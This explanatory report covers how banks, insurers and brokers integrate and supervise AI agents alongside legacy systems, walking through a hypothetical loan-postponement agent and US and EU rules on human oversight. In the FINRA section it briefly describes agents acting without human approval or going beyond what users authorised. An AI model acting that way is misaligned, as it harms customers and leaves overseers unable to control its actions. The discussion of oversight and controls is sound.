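# Human integration and supervision of AI agents in regulated legacy industries

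## What it takes to put an AI agent to work in an old, regulated business

An AI agent is software that uses a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to interpret and produce text) to plan a task and carry it out in several steps, with other software as its tools. Banks, insurers, securities firms and health systems use agents to answer customers, sort fraud alerts and prepare paperwork. These agents rarely work alone. Engineers connect them to the firm's databases, employees check or approve their work, and other people step in when something breaks or a customer complains. The firm pays for this labor as well as the software, so whether better AI will reduce the labor cost matters a good deal in deciding whether to use an agent.

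A chatbot answers each prompt and then waits for the next one. An agent carries on without further instructions once the user has set the task, and can start actions by itself, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). Taylor Wessing adds that agents can do this without human oversight, though firms tend not to use them that way. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed the teams behind 20 deployed agents in 2025 and found that even the agents facing outside customers typically assisted human experts, who made the final check.

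Firms automated office work long before language models by using fixed rules. A programmer writes out each condition (if the customer is less than 30 days late, approve), and the program applies it the same way every time. This works until a case arises that the programmer did not foresee. Insurers in particular have relied on such systems, according to *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation report from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities. An agent doesn't need a rule for each case, so it can help a customer who explains a problem badly or raises several at once. But it gives up some of the predictability of fixed rules. It also lacks the knowledge that employees have of their jobs without anyone having written it down, which Greg Ruppert, an executive at the US brokerage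 regulator FINRA, calls tacit knowledge in *Emerging Trend in GenAI*.

### Old systems and licensed firms

A legacy firm here means one that runs on old software and procedures it cannot easily switch off. Its central software is a system of record, the database whose entries count as the official facts, such as a hospital's patient charts or a bank's general ledger. The finance lecturer Joerg Osterrieder (2025) calls the ledger the single source of truth for a bank's financial position. If an agent tells a customer that a payment has moved to June while the ledger still shows May, the bank's other programs will treat the customer as late in May.

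The ledger is usually part of a core banking system, the back-end software that processes the day's transactions and updates accounts. Osterrieder (2026) describes a typical bank as a modern layer of apps and websites on top of a much older core, which holds the ledger, customer records and product rules. Much of that core is written in COBOL, a programming language from 1959, and runs on large central computers called mainframes.

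How common these old systems are depends on what one counts. Coalition Greenwich's *Even AI can't take down the mainframe* reports bank executives' estimates that more than half of core banking applications run on mainframes, and above 75% at some banks. The IT services company TCS puts the mainframe share at about 40% of core banking systems, and says about 90% of insurers depend on mainframes for critical work. Alexander (2026), in *DXC's Mainframe Engineering Services team helps banks master COBOL core banking*, repeats an undated Reuters figure that 43% of US core banking systems use COBOL. TCS and Alexander's employer, DXC, both sell services for old systems, so the numbers are good evidence that such systems are common, but not of any exact share. In Backbase's *The 57-year-old problem hiding in your core* (2026), a consultant who has advised banks for 30 years says the oldest system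 he has come across is 57 years old.

Old software causes problems for an agent because of the practices that grew up around it, not because of its age. Many core banking systems collect the day's changes and post them together at night, so a balance the agent reads in the afternoon may be that morning's. The software firm Lumenalta traces this to the days when paper cheques cleared overnight, and argues that it persists more because of caution than because of technical limits. Other programs may also have no way to request a change in a 1980s loan system, because its builders expected a clerk at a terminal. And the rules are hard to find. McKinsey's *Core banking in the age of AI* reports that product rules sit so deep in the core that a new fee can take months to launch, and TCS notes that many of the original developers have gone. Often, what remains of their reasoning is only what staff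 remember.

"Regulated" means that the firm needs permission to operate and must account for what it has done. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) charters (licenses), regulates and supervises US national banks, according to its *Cybersecurity and Financial System Resilience Report* (2026). Its examiners inspect each bank's books and controls. The bank must keep records that let an outsider reconstruct what it did, and it answers for harm to its customers. Insurers, hospitals and brokers have their own regulators and their own versions of these duties.

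All of this still applies when software does the work. Ruppert reminds brokers that FINRA's rules and the securities laws apply to generative AI as they do to anything else. Bank examiners can now draw on the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for evaluating a bank's use of AI, titled after the US administration's new name for the technology. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework creates no enforceable requirements and doesn't change a bank's underlying legal obligations.

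### One request, from message to ledger

A hypothetical bank uses an AI agent to handle requests to postpone loan payments. If a request is granted, the borrower can skip payments for an agreed time while interest continues to accrue. The FSB found that banks were more cautious about using AI in core financial decisions than in internal operations. This task is close to the line between the two, because the sums are small but each postponement changes the terms of a loan. The bank's written policy allows a borrower who is no more than 30 days behind to skip up to two payments, once in twelve months.

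A customer owes $9,000 on a car loan at 8% annual interest and pays $300 on the first of each month. On a Tuesday evening late in the month, the customer writes in the bank's app that their employer has cut their hours, and asks to skip the next two payments.

1. The agent recognises a postponement request and looks up the loan. It can do this because engineers spent months building a connection to the core system and setting limits on what the agent may read and change.
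2. The agent compares the loan with the policy. Before launch, employees who used to handle these requests turned the policy into exact rules and test cases. They also supplied a rule that nobody had ever written down: a "7" in an old comment field means the loan is in a legal dispute, and no one may alter it.
3. The agent works out the terms. Interest comes to $60 a month ($9,000 × 0.08 ÷ 12), so two skipped payments cost the customer about $120. The customer accepts.
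4. An employee reads the agent's summary, opens the loan record beside it and approves the postponement.
5. The agent puts the change in the queue for the night's batch. At two in the morning the core system posts it, and only then does the postponement become official.
6. The next day an employee compares the list of approved postponements with the ledger and looks into any that do not match.
7. Ten days later the customer phones about a late-fee notice. The program that sends notices had taken its due dates from a file that another system copied before the batch ran. A service employee cancels the fee.

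The agent did everything right, and the case still took the time of several people.

Their work falls into three kinds. Integration comes before launch and gives the agent the access, data, rules and tests it needs to act inside this particular bank. The bank's engineers may do it, or the vendor's, including "forward-deployed engineers" who work inside the customer's organisation. Supervision is the continuing work of approving, checking and correcting what the agent does, and stopping it if necessary. In this case, that means the approval on Tuesday evening and the comparison with the ledger the next day.

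Support work also follows launch. The bank supports its customers, as in the phone call about the fee, and the vendor supports the bank with fixes, retesting and changes of model. The vendor's work is easy to overlook because customers don't see it. Improvements in AI create support work, at least for a while. Pan and colleagues found that teams fit their instructions and tests so closely to one model's behaviour that a newer model can break a working agent, and that some teams therefore keep old models running beside new ones.

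### In the loop, on the loop, and escalation

The employee who approved the postponement was a human in the loop, a person who must approve an action before it takes effect. The OCC used a similar arrangement for its own framework. Its staff prepared the document with the help of AI and, according to a footnote, a human reviewed, edited and approved it.

The bank could instead let the agent send postponements to the ledger by itself while an employee, called a human on the loop, watches and can step in. In Morrison Foerster's account of the OCC's terms, the monitoring must be active and the person must have both the authority and the practical ability to intervene. Practical ability is harder to ensure, because an employee who sees 400 postponements pass in an hour has little chance of spotting a mistaken one. The old core may help here. It posts nothing until the night's batch, so the employee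 has until then to pull a mistaken change out of the queue, whereas a real-time ledger would have recorded it at once.

Escalation means handing a case from the agent to a person. For example, the bank can instruct the agent to stop and pass the conversation to an employee if the customer asks for four months or mentions a death in the family. The software vendor Prove AI describes two ways to handle a bank's money-laundering alerts. An analyst can approve every alert, or the software can close the low-risk ones and leave the rest to an analyst. In the second design, the review share (the fraction of cases that goes to a person) depends on a threshold that someone at the bank sets and can change. The FSB's final guidance of October 2026 calls for clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, as Reuters reported in The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls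 for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026).

All three terms describe where a person is placed, but not whether that person's oversight works. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that having an overseer does not guarantee reliable oversight, and that long use of automated systems weakens the skills an overseer needs.

### Why the people are there

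Each human task in the example exists for at least one of three reasons: the agent may make errors, the firm's systems and procedures may be unable to do the job without help, or the law may require a person, a record or a remedy. A rough way to tell the reasons apart is to imagine removing one and ask whether the task would still be needed. Even with a flawless agent, the bank would still need the employee who compares the list with the ledger, because the batch could still fail.

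| Human task | Main source of the need | Likely effect of a better agent |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting the agent to the core | Old systems | Fewer errors change little; skill at writing and testing code could shorten the work |
| Writing down the rule about the "7" | Old procedures | Small, since someone who knows the rule still has to supply it |
| Approving each postponement | Agent's errors, perhaps also the law | Large if errors are the only reason, none if the law requires a person |
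| Comparing approvals with the ledger | Old systems, record-keeping duties | Small for the need; an agent might do part of the comparing |
| Cancelling the mistaken late fee | Old systems, duties to the customer | Small, unless the agent can find and fix such faults in other programs |
| Retesting after a change of model | Agent's errors | Mixed: fewer failures, but each new model needs a new test |

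The reasons for keeping a person involved often overlap, so it is easy to overestimate the effect of better AI. If a bank keeps an approver both because the agent makes mistakes and because a rule requires one, eliminating the mistakes won't save the cost of the approver unless the rule changes too.

The OCC suggests that a bank's controls could grow with the consequences of a failure and with how much power the bank gives the technology to act, however sophisticated that technology is. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents (the OCC uses "agent" more broadly than the definition above). So a bank that trusts a better agent with larger decisions might end up adding controls even as the error rate falls.

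The question is which of the three reasons creates each piece of human work around an agent, and how much of that work would remain if the agent became more reliable or more capable. Answering it takes several kinds of evidence. Legal texts establish what a firm must do, though a firm may do more out of caution, or less. Project reports and job advertisements show what connecting an agent involves and whom firms hire for it, but vendors tend to publish their successes. Calculations and tests can show how the need for review falls as errors become rarer, given assumptions about the cost of a mistake and of a reviewer's time. Experiments can test whether a reviewer would catch the mistake, but they often use simpler tasks than a bank's. Surveys and usage records show what firms actually do, but they age quickly and seldom reveal why. For example, a bank that reviews every case might be obeying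 a rule or might distrust its agent. In customer service, some firms have replaced people with AI and the public has seen some of the results, though failures are more likely to make the news than successes.

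## Legal texts that hold a firm responsible for its agent

US banking and securities regulation probably doesn't require an employee to approve each loan postponement, as one does in the example. The main texts hold the firm responsible for what its agent does and let the firm decide where, or whether, a person approves anything. The firm still needs people to keep records, explain refusals to customers and oversee the software's supplier. Some other laws do call for human involvement, including the EU's AI Act and some laws on health insurance.

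A bank that violates a statute or a regulation has broken the law. Guidance, which describes what an agency considers good practice, is less binding, though examiners may have it in mind when they inspect the bank. Most of what US bank regulators have written about AI is guidance or something even less binding.

### The model rules and the footnote about agents

SR 11-7 was the main guidance on software behind a bank's decisions for fifteen years. The Federal Reserve and the OCC issued it in April 2011 as a letter on model risk management, which is a bank's practice of validating, monitoring and documenting the quantitative models it relies on, such as a formula that predicts which borrowers will default. The letter followed the 2008 financial crisis. According to the American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, banks before the crisis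 relied on risk models that underestimated how far losses would move together under stress, and too few independent people challenged the results. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted the same guidance in 2017.

On April 17, 2026, the three agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new letter also replaces a 2021 statement about models that banks use against money laundering. The OCC withdrew its handbook on model risk management and a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring in a companion bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026).

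SR 26-2 keeps much of the old practice as a description of good work. A bank keeps an inventory of its models, generally validates each one before first use, and compares the outputs with what later happened. It also arranges for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent enough to be objective and have the standing to force a change. How much of this a model needs depends on how many of the bank's decisions rely on it and what the bank uses it for. But the agencies expect the letter to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it.

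The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into numerical estimates. They exclude simple arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules with no such theory behind it. In a footnote, they also exclude generative and agentic AI because they consider these "novel and rapidly evolving".

SR 26-2 covers no part of the postponement agent. The $60 of monthly interest is simple arithmetic, the policy on who may skip a payment is a set of fixed rules, and the footnote excludes the language model that interprets the customer's message and plans the steps. The bank might add a score that estimates, from the histories of past borrowers, how likely this customer is to default after a postponement. That score would be a model in the agencies' sense, so the advice on validating and monitoring would apply to it. The agent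 that reads the score and changes the loan would still not be covered, although it could do more damage than the score.

Two other sentences in the footnotes matter for agents. In the first, the agencies write that a bank's own risk management and governance should guide its choice of controls for any tool the letter does not cover. Similarly, when the OCC proposed to free more banks from its detailed standards on risk governance, it still expected those banks to manage their risks well, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). In the second, the agencies reserve the option to act against violations of law and against "unsafe or unsound practices" that stem from poor management of model risk. Banking law has long used that phrase for conduct that lets a regulator step in even where no specific rule forbids it. This power comes from statute, so a bank can't escape it by pointing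 out that its agent is not a "model".

The OCC added in April that the agencies planned to publish a request for information on model risk, and in particular on banks' use of generative and agentic AI. Such a request asks banks and the public for their views but sets no rules. A month later the law firm Goodwin took an OCC report on banking risks as a sign of coming guidance, as the title of its *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) indicates. The OCC did publish a document about AI in November, but wrote it for its own examiners.

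### What an examiner may ask about an agent

The document is Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence: Supervisory Framework*, of November 4, 2026. Citing Executive Order 14434, the OCC uses "Super Intelligence" in the administration's sense, for everything that federal law had called artificial intelligence, together with the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". The term can therefore cover a simple program that sorts fraud alerts, whereas researchers normally reserve "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than people.

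A footnote links the framework to the April letter. The principles of model risk management already apply to AI that is neither generative nor agentic, so the OCC considers the new framework more applicable to generative and agentic AI, which SR 26-2 left out. However, the OCC did not fill that gap with duties for banks. It doesn't expect a bank to use the framework to assess itself, as Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports. Examiners are not to treat AI as a separate category of risk, so if an agent sends out wrong due dates, the bank has an operational problem and perhaps a compliance problem.

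The framework has sixteen components, which the OCC groups under six "pillars". The right-hand column below applies each of them to the hypothetical bank.

| Pillar | What an examiner may consider | In the case of the postponement agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Which actions the agent may take | It may move due dates on car loans but may not change an interest rate |
| Risk | What follows if an output or action is wrong | A late fee, and perhaps a false report to a credit bureau |
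| Control | What prevents unauthorised or unsafe actions | An employee's approval, and a block on loans in legal dispute |
| Oversight | Who monitors the agent and who answers for its use | A named manager in loan servicing, who receives regular error figures |
| Resilience | How the bank contains and repairs a failure while business goes on | Staff can switch the agent off and take requests by phone |
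| Assurance | What evidence there is that the controls still work | Test results after each change of model, and an internal audit |

Human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop arrangements appear under both control and oversight, but the OCC prescribes neither. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, the level of human involvement may depend on factors such as the possible consequences, the agent's autonomy, whether the bank can reverse an action, and the number of actions.

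Those factors could support either lighter or closer supervision of the postponement agent. Each mistake is small and the bank can usually undo it, which favours letting the agent run while someone monitors it. But the number of requests favours closer supervision. If a large local employer shuts and 3,000 borrowers write in on the same evening, one misread rule could produce 3,000 wrong due dates by morning. The framework leaves the decision to the bank, which needs someone who can explain it to an examiner.

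The framework ends with an illustrative method for sorting uses of AI into risk tiers. A bank may consider, for example, how sensitive the data is, how well the bank can explain a decision, how broad the agent's permissions are and how many other systems depend on the agent. The OCC also lists the degree of human oversight and "transfer of agency", meaning how much of the power to act has passed from people to the software. Both the risk tier and the strength of the bank's controls may depend on potential consequences rather than technical sophistication.

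This could reduce the savings from better AI even if the bank doesn't give the agent larger decisions, because human oversight is one of the criteria for the tier. If the bank removes the approver because the agent has become more accurate, it gives the software more power and reduces oversight at the same time, so the same agent may move to a higher tier. For uses with higher consequences, the OCC suggests narrower autonomy, more independent validation and stronger recovery arrangements. The bank might then spend some of the approver's salary on testers. Nobody can estimate the amount from the framework, which qualifies nearly every sentence with "may" or "could".

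Average accuracy may not satisfy an examiner either. Morrison Foerster notes that monitoring may cover rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance. Suppose a new model raises the share of postponements handled correctly from 98% to 99.5%, but only one request in 5,000 involves a loan in legal dispute. The bank could tell little from this large improvement about whether the agent has become less likely to alter such a loan. At 1,000 requests a month, the bank would see one of these cases about every five months. To learn anything sooner, it would need an employee to write artificial test cases.

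Banks face these questions in practice whether or not the framework binds them. *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026) reported last summer that OCC and Federal Reserve examiners had begun to raise AI in every routine examination, with detailed questions about governance, suppliers and "kill switches", the means of shutting a system down. No text described so far requires the hypothetical bank to have a kill switch for its postponement agent, but examiners may still ask how its staff would turn the agent off.

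### State examiners and the international standard

Most US banks have a state charter, and state agencies supervise about 79% of the country's banks by number, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). The very largest banks mostly hold national charters and so answer to the OCC. In September 2026 the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), the state agencies' umbrella group, published questions that examiners may ask about AI, documents they may request and risk tiers they may use. CSBS also has an advisory panel on AI with members from universities, industry and nonprofit organisations.

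For a small bank, a published list of documents could matter more than a principle. If an examiner may ask for an inventory of AI tools, an employee will probably compile one, even though no regulation mentions it. The Treasury Department has tried to make this easier. *New AI Risk Management Guides Can Help Community Banks* (Kuehner-Hebert, 2026) describes the first two of the department's six planned resources, a glossary of AI terms and a risk management framework for financial firms, both issued in February.

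The Financial Stability Board has no power over individual banks, and its recommendations take effect only as far as national authorities adopt them. Its 2026 consultation on responsible adoption of AI collected sound practices from several countries. The final version from October includes triggers for human approval, which brings it closer than the American texts to recommending human involvement. The triggers do not require a person to approve everything, so the hypothetical bank could use its escalation rules for this purpose and let the agent handle the rest.

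### Brokers and the duty to supervise

FINRA Rule 3110 is binding on securities firms and requires each one to maintain a supervisory system that is "reasonably designed" and fits its business. The duty stays the same when an agent does work that a junior broker used to do. A firm can comply even if an occasional error occurs, but it may be in violation if nobody designed any supervision for its agent, whether or not the agent has made errors.

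Rule 3110 requires a registered principal (a licensed supervisor) to review the firm's securities transactions. The firm may use a risk-based system that concentrates on the most likely problems, and does not have to examine every transaction in detail. The rule thus ensures that someone is responsible for supervision, but largely lets the firm decide what share of transactions to review.

In *GenAI*, a chapter of its 2026 report on regulatory oversight, FINRA warns that an AI agent may act without human approval or go beyond what the user authorised. The agent may reason through so many steps that nobody can trace how it reached an outcome. It may also disclose sensitive data, lack knowledge of the industry, or pursue a badly designed goal that harms investors. FINRA suggests that firms consider how to monitor an agent's access to systems, where to put a human in the loop, and how to track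 and restrict what the agent does.

Better AI would reduce some of these risks much more than others. A more capable model probably knows more about the securities business, but it may be no easier to trace, particularly if users give it longer tasks because it has improved. Whether an agent exceeds its authority also depends partly on whether anyone wrote down the limits of that authority. The firm has to do this as part of integration, however good the agent is.

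FINRA also mentions firms that use generative AI for supervision itself, for example to pick out suspicious messages for a supervisor to read. These firms' written procedures may then need to address the tool's integrity, reliability and accuracy.

### Reasons, records and suppliers

Some of the firmest duties come from older laws that were not written for AI. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a US lender that refuses credit to notify the applicant, generally within 30 days of a completed application. The lender must either give the specific reasons or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. Citing the lender's "internal standards" is not specific enough.

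Language models write explanations well, so an agent can give a refused applicant a specific, courteous and plausible reason that had nothing to do with the decision. It is safer to have ordinary software apply the bank's written rules and record which one the applicant failed, and to use the agent only to put that result into plain words. Engineers and loan officers have to connect the software's record to the agent's explanation before launch. A better model might give false reasons less often, but the bank would still need a way to show that a reason was the true one.

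It is less clear whether the duty covers a refused postponement. The Act defines credit to include a right to defer payment of a debt, and a postponement looks like one. But Regulation B does not treat action on an account in connection with delinquency or default as a refusal of credit, so the answer might differ between a customer who is up to date and one who is 20 days behind. A lawyer has to decide, unless the bank avoids the question by sending every refused customer a specific reason.

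Firms must also keep records. Regulation B requires a lender to keep applications for consumer credit, and the information it used to evaluate them, for 25 months. Securities and Exchange Commission rules require brokers to keep their business communications for at least three years. Nobody drafted these rules with agents in mind, and an agent's work makes it harder to say what a complete record is. For example, a ledger may show that a due date moved from May to July. To reconstruct why, an examiner would also need the customer's message, the balance the agent saw (which may have been out of date), the version of the policy then in force and the name of the employee who approved the change. FINRA suggests that firms store prompts and outputs and track which version of the model they used and when.

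The logs contain private information about customers, so a bank can't solve the problem by keeping everything forever. Morrison Foerster lists limits on data collection and the eventual deletion of data among the privacy matters a bank may consider. Somebody therefore has to decide which parts of a log are part of the official record and when to erase the rest. Once the engineers have built the logging, it takes little labor per case. The amount of labor hardly depends on the agent's error rate, since a bank needs records of correct postponements too.

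Few banks train their own language models, and many buy the whole agent. Under guidance that the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC issued jointly in 2023, a bank stays responsible for an activity after handing it to someone else. The guidance also describes how a bank should choose a supplier, negotiate the contract, monitor the work and end the relationship. SR 26-2, in its passage on suppliers' models, notes that the bank may never receive the code, data or method behind the product. The Federal Reserve still regards validating and continuing to monitor such a product as sound practice.

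That passage does not formally apply to an agent, but an agent poses the same problem or a worse one. Morrison Foerster notes that a bank may adapt its validation to models that a supplier updates continuously. If the supplier of the postponement agent changes the underlying model, the bank's earlier tests were run on a product it no longer uses. Someone has to learn of the change, rerun the test cases and decide whether the agent may keep working in the meantime. The bank's compliance also depends on vendor support, because without warning from the supplier the bank may not notice the change.

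A firm cannot easily shift the cost of a failure to its supplier. American Banker reports that suppliers' contracts cap their liability at twelve months of fees, and that since January insurers have had standard wording to exclude generative AI from general liability policies. If the hypothetical bank pays $200,000 a year for its agent and a fault costs $1 million in refunds and repairs, it could recover at most a fifth of the loss under such a cap. This gives the bank a reason to pay for checking even where no examiner asks for it.

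### Whether the silence is a danger

American Banker's piece argues that the agencies were right to stop applying SR 11-7 to language models but wrong not to replace it. Under that guidance, each model had an owner, an independent validator and a threshold for acceptable performance. When agents pass work to one another, one agent's error becomes the next agent's input, and it is less clear who is responsible. Examiners will still ask how a bank tests its agents, and the bank can choose its answer but cannot know in advance whether it will be good enough.

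Some of the supporting evidence is weak. The piece cites a 978% rise in US lawsuits related to generative AI between 2021 and 2025, but hardly anyone used the technology in 2021, so almost any later number would be a large percentage increase. It also relies on a finding by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that SR 11-7 was legally a "rule" despite its label. That finding concerned the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to submit rules to Congress, and does not show that the guidance bound banks. The piece also responded to the April letter, before the OCC had given examiners a framework for agents. Its central complaint still holds, because the framework gives examiners questions to ask but doesn't say which answers are acceptable.

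The American Bankers Association, an industry group, welcomed the April guidance for leaving room for responsible innovation. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell's memo *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the new approach as more flexible and based on principles. Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have some of the tools they need. There is a good practical argument for flexibility. A rule written for chatbots a few years ago might have required an employee to read each answer before a customer saw it. The same rule would be unworkable or meaningless for an agent that takes forty steps to handle one request. The OCC calls its framework a living document and expects to revise it regularly.

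Flexibility works only if examiners can object when a bank uses it badly, and in 2026 their grounds for objecting narrowed. Under an OCC rule, which CustomsMobile reproduces as it stood on August 24, examiners' criticism should concern specific matters that could weaken the bank, harm consumers or lead to violations of law. Three days later the OCC and the FDIC finalised standards that direct examiners towards material financial risks, according to Sanneh (2026), *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*. The regulators said they aimed to turn attention away from process and documentation, according to Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*. The standards were proposed in October 2025, partly to define "unsafe or unsound practice", as Davis Wright Tremaine notes. SR 26-2 reserves the power to act against such practices.

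The OCC also narrowed its manuals, and failing to meet its safety and soundness standards no longer counts by itself as a violation of law for enforcement purposes, according to Forvis Mazars' *FinReg Focus*. The same conduct may still justify action on another ground. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reported that in October the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to scrap the new limits, warning that they could obstruct oversight of growing AI risks.

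The change probably matters a good deal for the postponement agent. Incomplete logs about $300 car payments are a process and documentation problem that will not cause a bank to fail, so a federal examiner who thinks the logs are inadequate now has less support for objecting. But the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has not changed, and a customer who pays a wrongful fee can still complain or sue.

The flexible approach seems better for approval, because the right amount of human review varies so much from task to task. The critics are right that it leaves banks unsure how much review is enough. That uncertainty alone may lead a cautious bank to keep the approver, because an employee's name beside every postponement is easy to show an examiner, while a statistical argument that no approver is needed is harder to make and easier to dispute. If so, the approver's job depends more on how the bank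 reads the rules than on the rules themselves, and a lower error rate will eliminate the job only when someone at the bank is willing to defend that decision.

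## Legal texts that require a person to oversee or decide

Under California law, a health insurer must have a clinician make any decision to refuse a treatment as medically unnecessary, however accurate its software becomes. A US bank, by contrast, can choose whether to involve a person in loan postponements.

Laws that name a human role differ in what they require the person to do. The EU's AI Act calls for people who can monitor a system and intervene. The EU's data protection law restricts decisions made without human involvement. US health insurance rules mostly reserve one decision for a person, the refusal of care on medical grounds, so they require much less labor than a rule covering every decision would.

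### Which uses count as high-risk in the EU

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Many of these appear in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses. In credit, the list includes systems that evaluate a person's creditworthiness, except those used to detect financial fraud. In insurance, it includes systems for risk assessment and pricing in life and health policies. In health care, it includes systems that help public authorities decide who is eligible for services, and systems that rank emergency patients by urgency. AI in products such as medical devices can also be high-risk under a separate list, Annex I.

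These categories are narrower than they sound. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) exclude software that only sets the price of a loan, and all car and home insurance. They also exclude "claims management" in health insurance, which means working out whether a claim is valid under the policy and how much to pay. An insurer's AI is therefore high-risk when it helps decide whether to sell someone a health policy, but probably not when it helps decide whether to pay for their operation. The draft is not binding, and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year.

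A European bank's loan postponement agent would probably not be high-risk if it only applied the bank's fixed policy. Its status would be less clear if it also used a default score. The Commission describes creditworthiness as a person's ability and willingness to meet their obligations, which is roughly what the score estimates. The Commission excludes systems that solely monitor existing loans for the bank's internal purposes, but this bank would use the score to decide what a customer gets, so it would be safer to assume that the system is high-risk. Splitting the work among several agents probably wouldn't change that. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that the draft also covers agents that coordinate linked actions if those actions serve a high-risk purpose.

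A system with a listed use can still be exempt from the high-risk class if it does only narrow procedural or preparatory work. In one of the Commission's examples, software that summarises medical reports for an official who decides on health benefits is exempt if the official must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. By contrast, a chatbot that answers the official's legal questions about a particular application is high-risk, even though the official makes the final decision. Because the review helps to keep the summarising software out of the high-risk class, a public body may keep someone reading the reports even if the summaries are never wrong.

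### What Articles 14 and 26 require

Article 14 is mainly about design. The provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, must build it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves oddly and interpret its output. They must also be able to disregard or reverse a result and stop the system safely. The provider must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when available evidence contradicts it.

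Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each credit or insurance decision. By contrast, when a system identifies someone remotely by their face or other bodily features, two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. The legislators apparently chose not to require case-by-case approval for banks and insurers, so a human on the loop could be enough if that person really can intervene. But the oversight measures must fit the system's risks and level of autonomy, much as in the OCC's framework.

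Article 26 sets out the duties of the deployer, the firm that uses the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the firm must assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and support them. A junior employee who needs a manager's permission to overrule the agent would probably lack the authority. The firm must also monitor the system, suspend it if it appears to pose a serious risk, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. It must tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps to make decisions about them.

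Banks and insurers can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules that EU financial law already imposes on them, but they must still assign trained people to oversight. The Act doesn't specify how many overseers a firm needs or what share of decisions they must review, and it lets each firm organise its own staff. Complying could therefore take anything from one well-trained employee to a large department.

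*Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of over-reliance. For example, a provider can warn in its manual that people tend to trust the system too much, but a bank using the system decides whether a reviewer handles ten cases an hour or a hundred. Article 26 partly addresses workload, since a reviewer without enough time arguably lacks the "necessary support" it requires, but it sets no limit.

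### New dates and unchanged wording

The duties in Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. In July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. The legislators explained that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, had come out. A firm that follows such a standard can presume that it meets the corresponding duty. Without a standard for oversight, firms have to work out for themselves what "effectively overseen" means.

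The Omnibus did not change the wording of Article 14 or Article 26. The European Commission's *Article 14* page labels passages that the Omnibus amended and shows no such label on this article, and the Omnibus contains no amendment to Article 26. The Omnibus did, however, change some related rules. The Commission may now limit how Article 14 applies to AI in certain regulated products if other EU law protects people at least as well. The Omnibus also weakened the general duty to train staff about AI. Firms must now support their employees' "AI literacy" but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The stricter requirement in Article 26 for competent, trained overseers of high-risk systems remains.

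Older systems may be exempt from these duties for longer. If a private insurer launches a pricing system before December 2027, the high-risk rules will apply to it only if its design later changes significantly. Public authorities do not get this open-ended exemption and must comply by August 2030. The exemption gives private firms a reason not to change old systems, because replacing a language model with a more accurate one might count as a significant change and trigger the oversight duties.

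### Decisions that no person took part in

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Article 22 concerns decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects for a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the EU's Court of Justice reads Article 22 as prohibiting such decisions in principle, so it protects people even if they never invoke it.

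A firm may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the firm relies on a contract or on consent, it must let the person reach a human, state their view and contest the decision. In November 2025 the Commission proposed allowing the contract exception even where a human could have made the same decision.

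In 2018 guidelines, Europe's data protection authorities took the view that a token gesture is not enough and that the person needs the authority and competence to change the decision. Without this requirement, the word "solely" would appear to let a firm avoid the rule by having an employee click "approve" on everything. Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* notes that the word has long caused concern.

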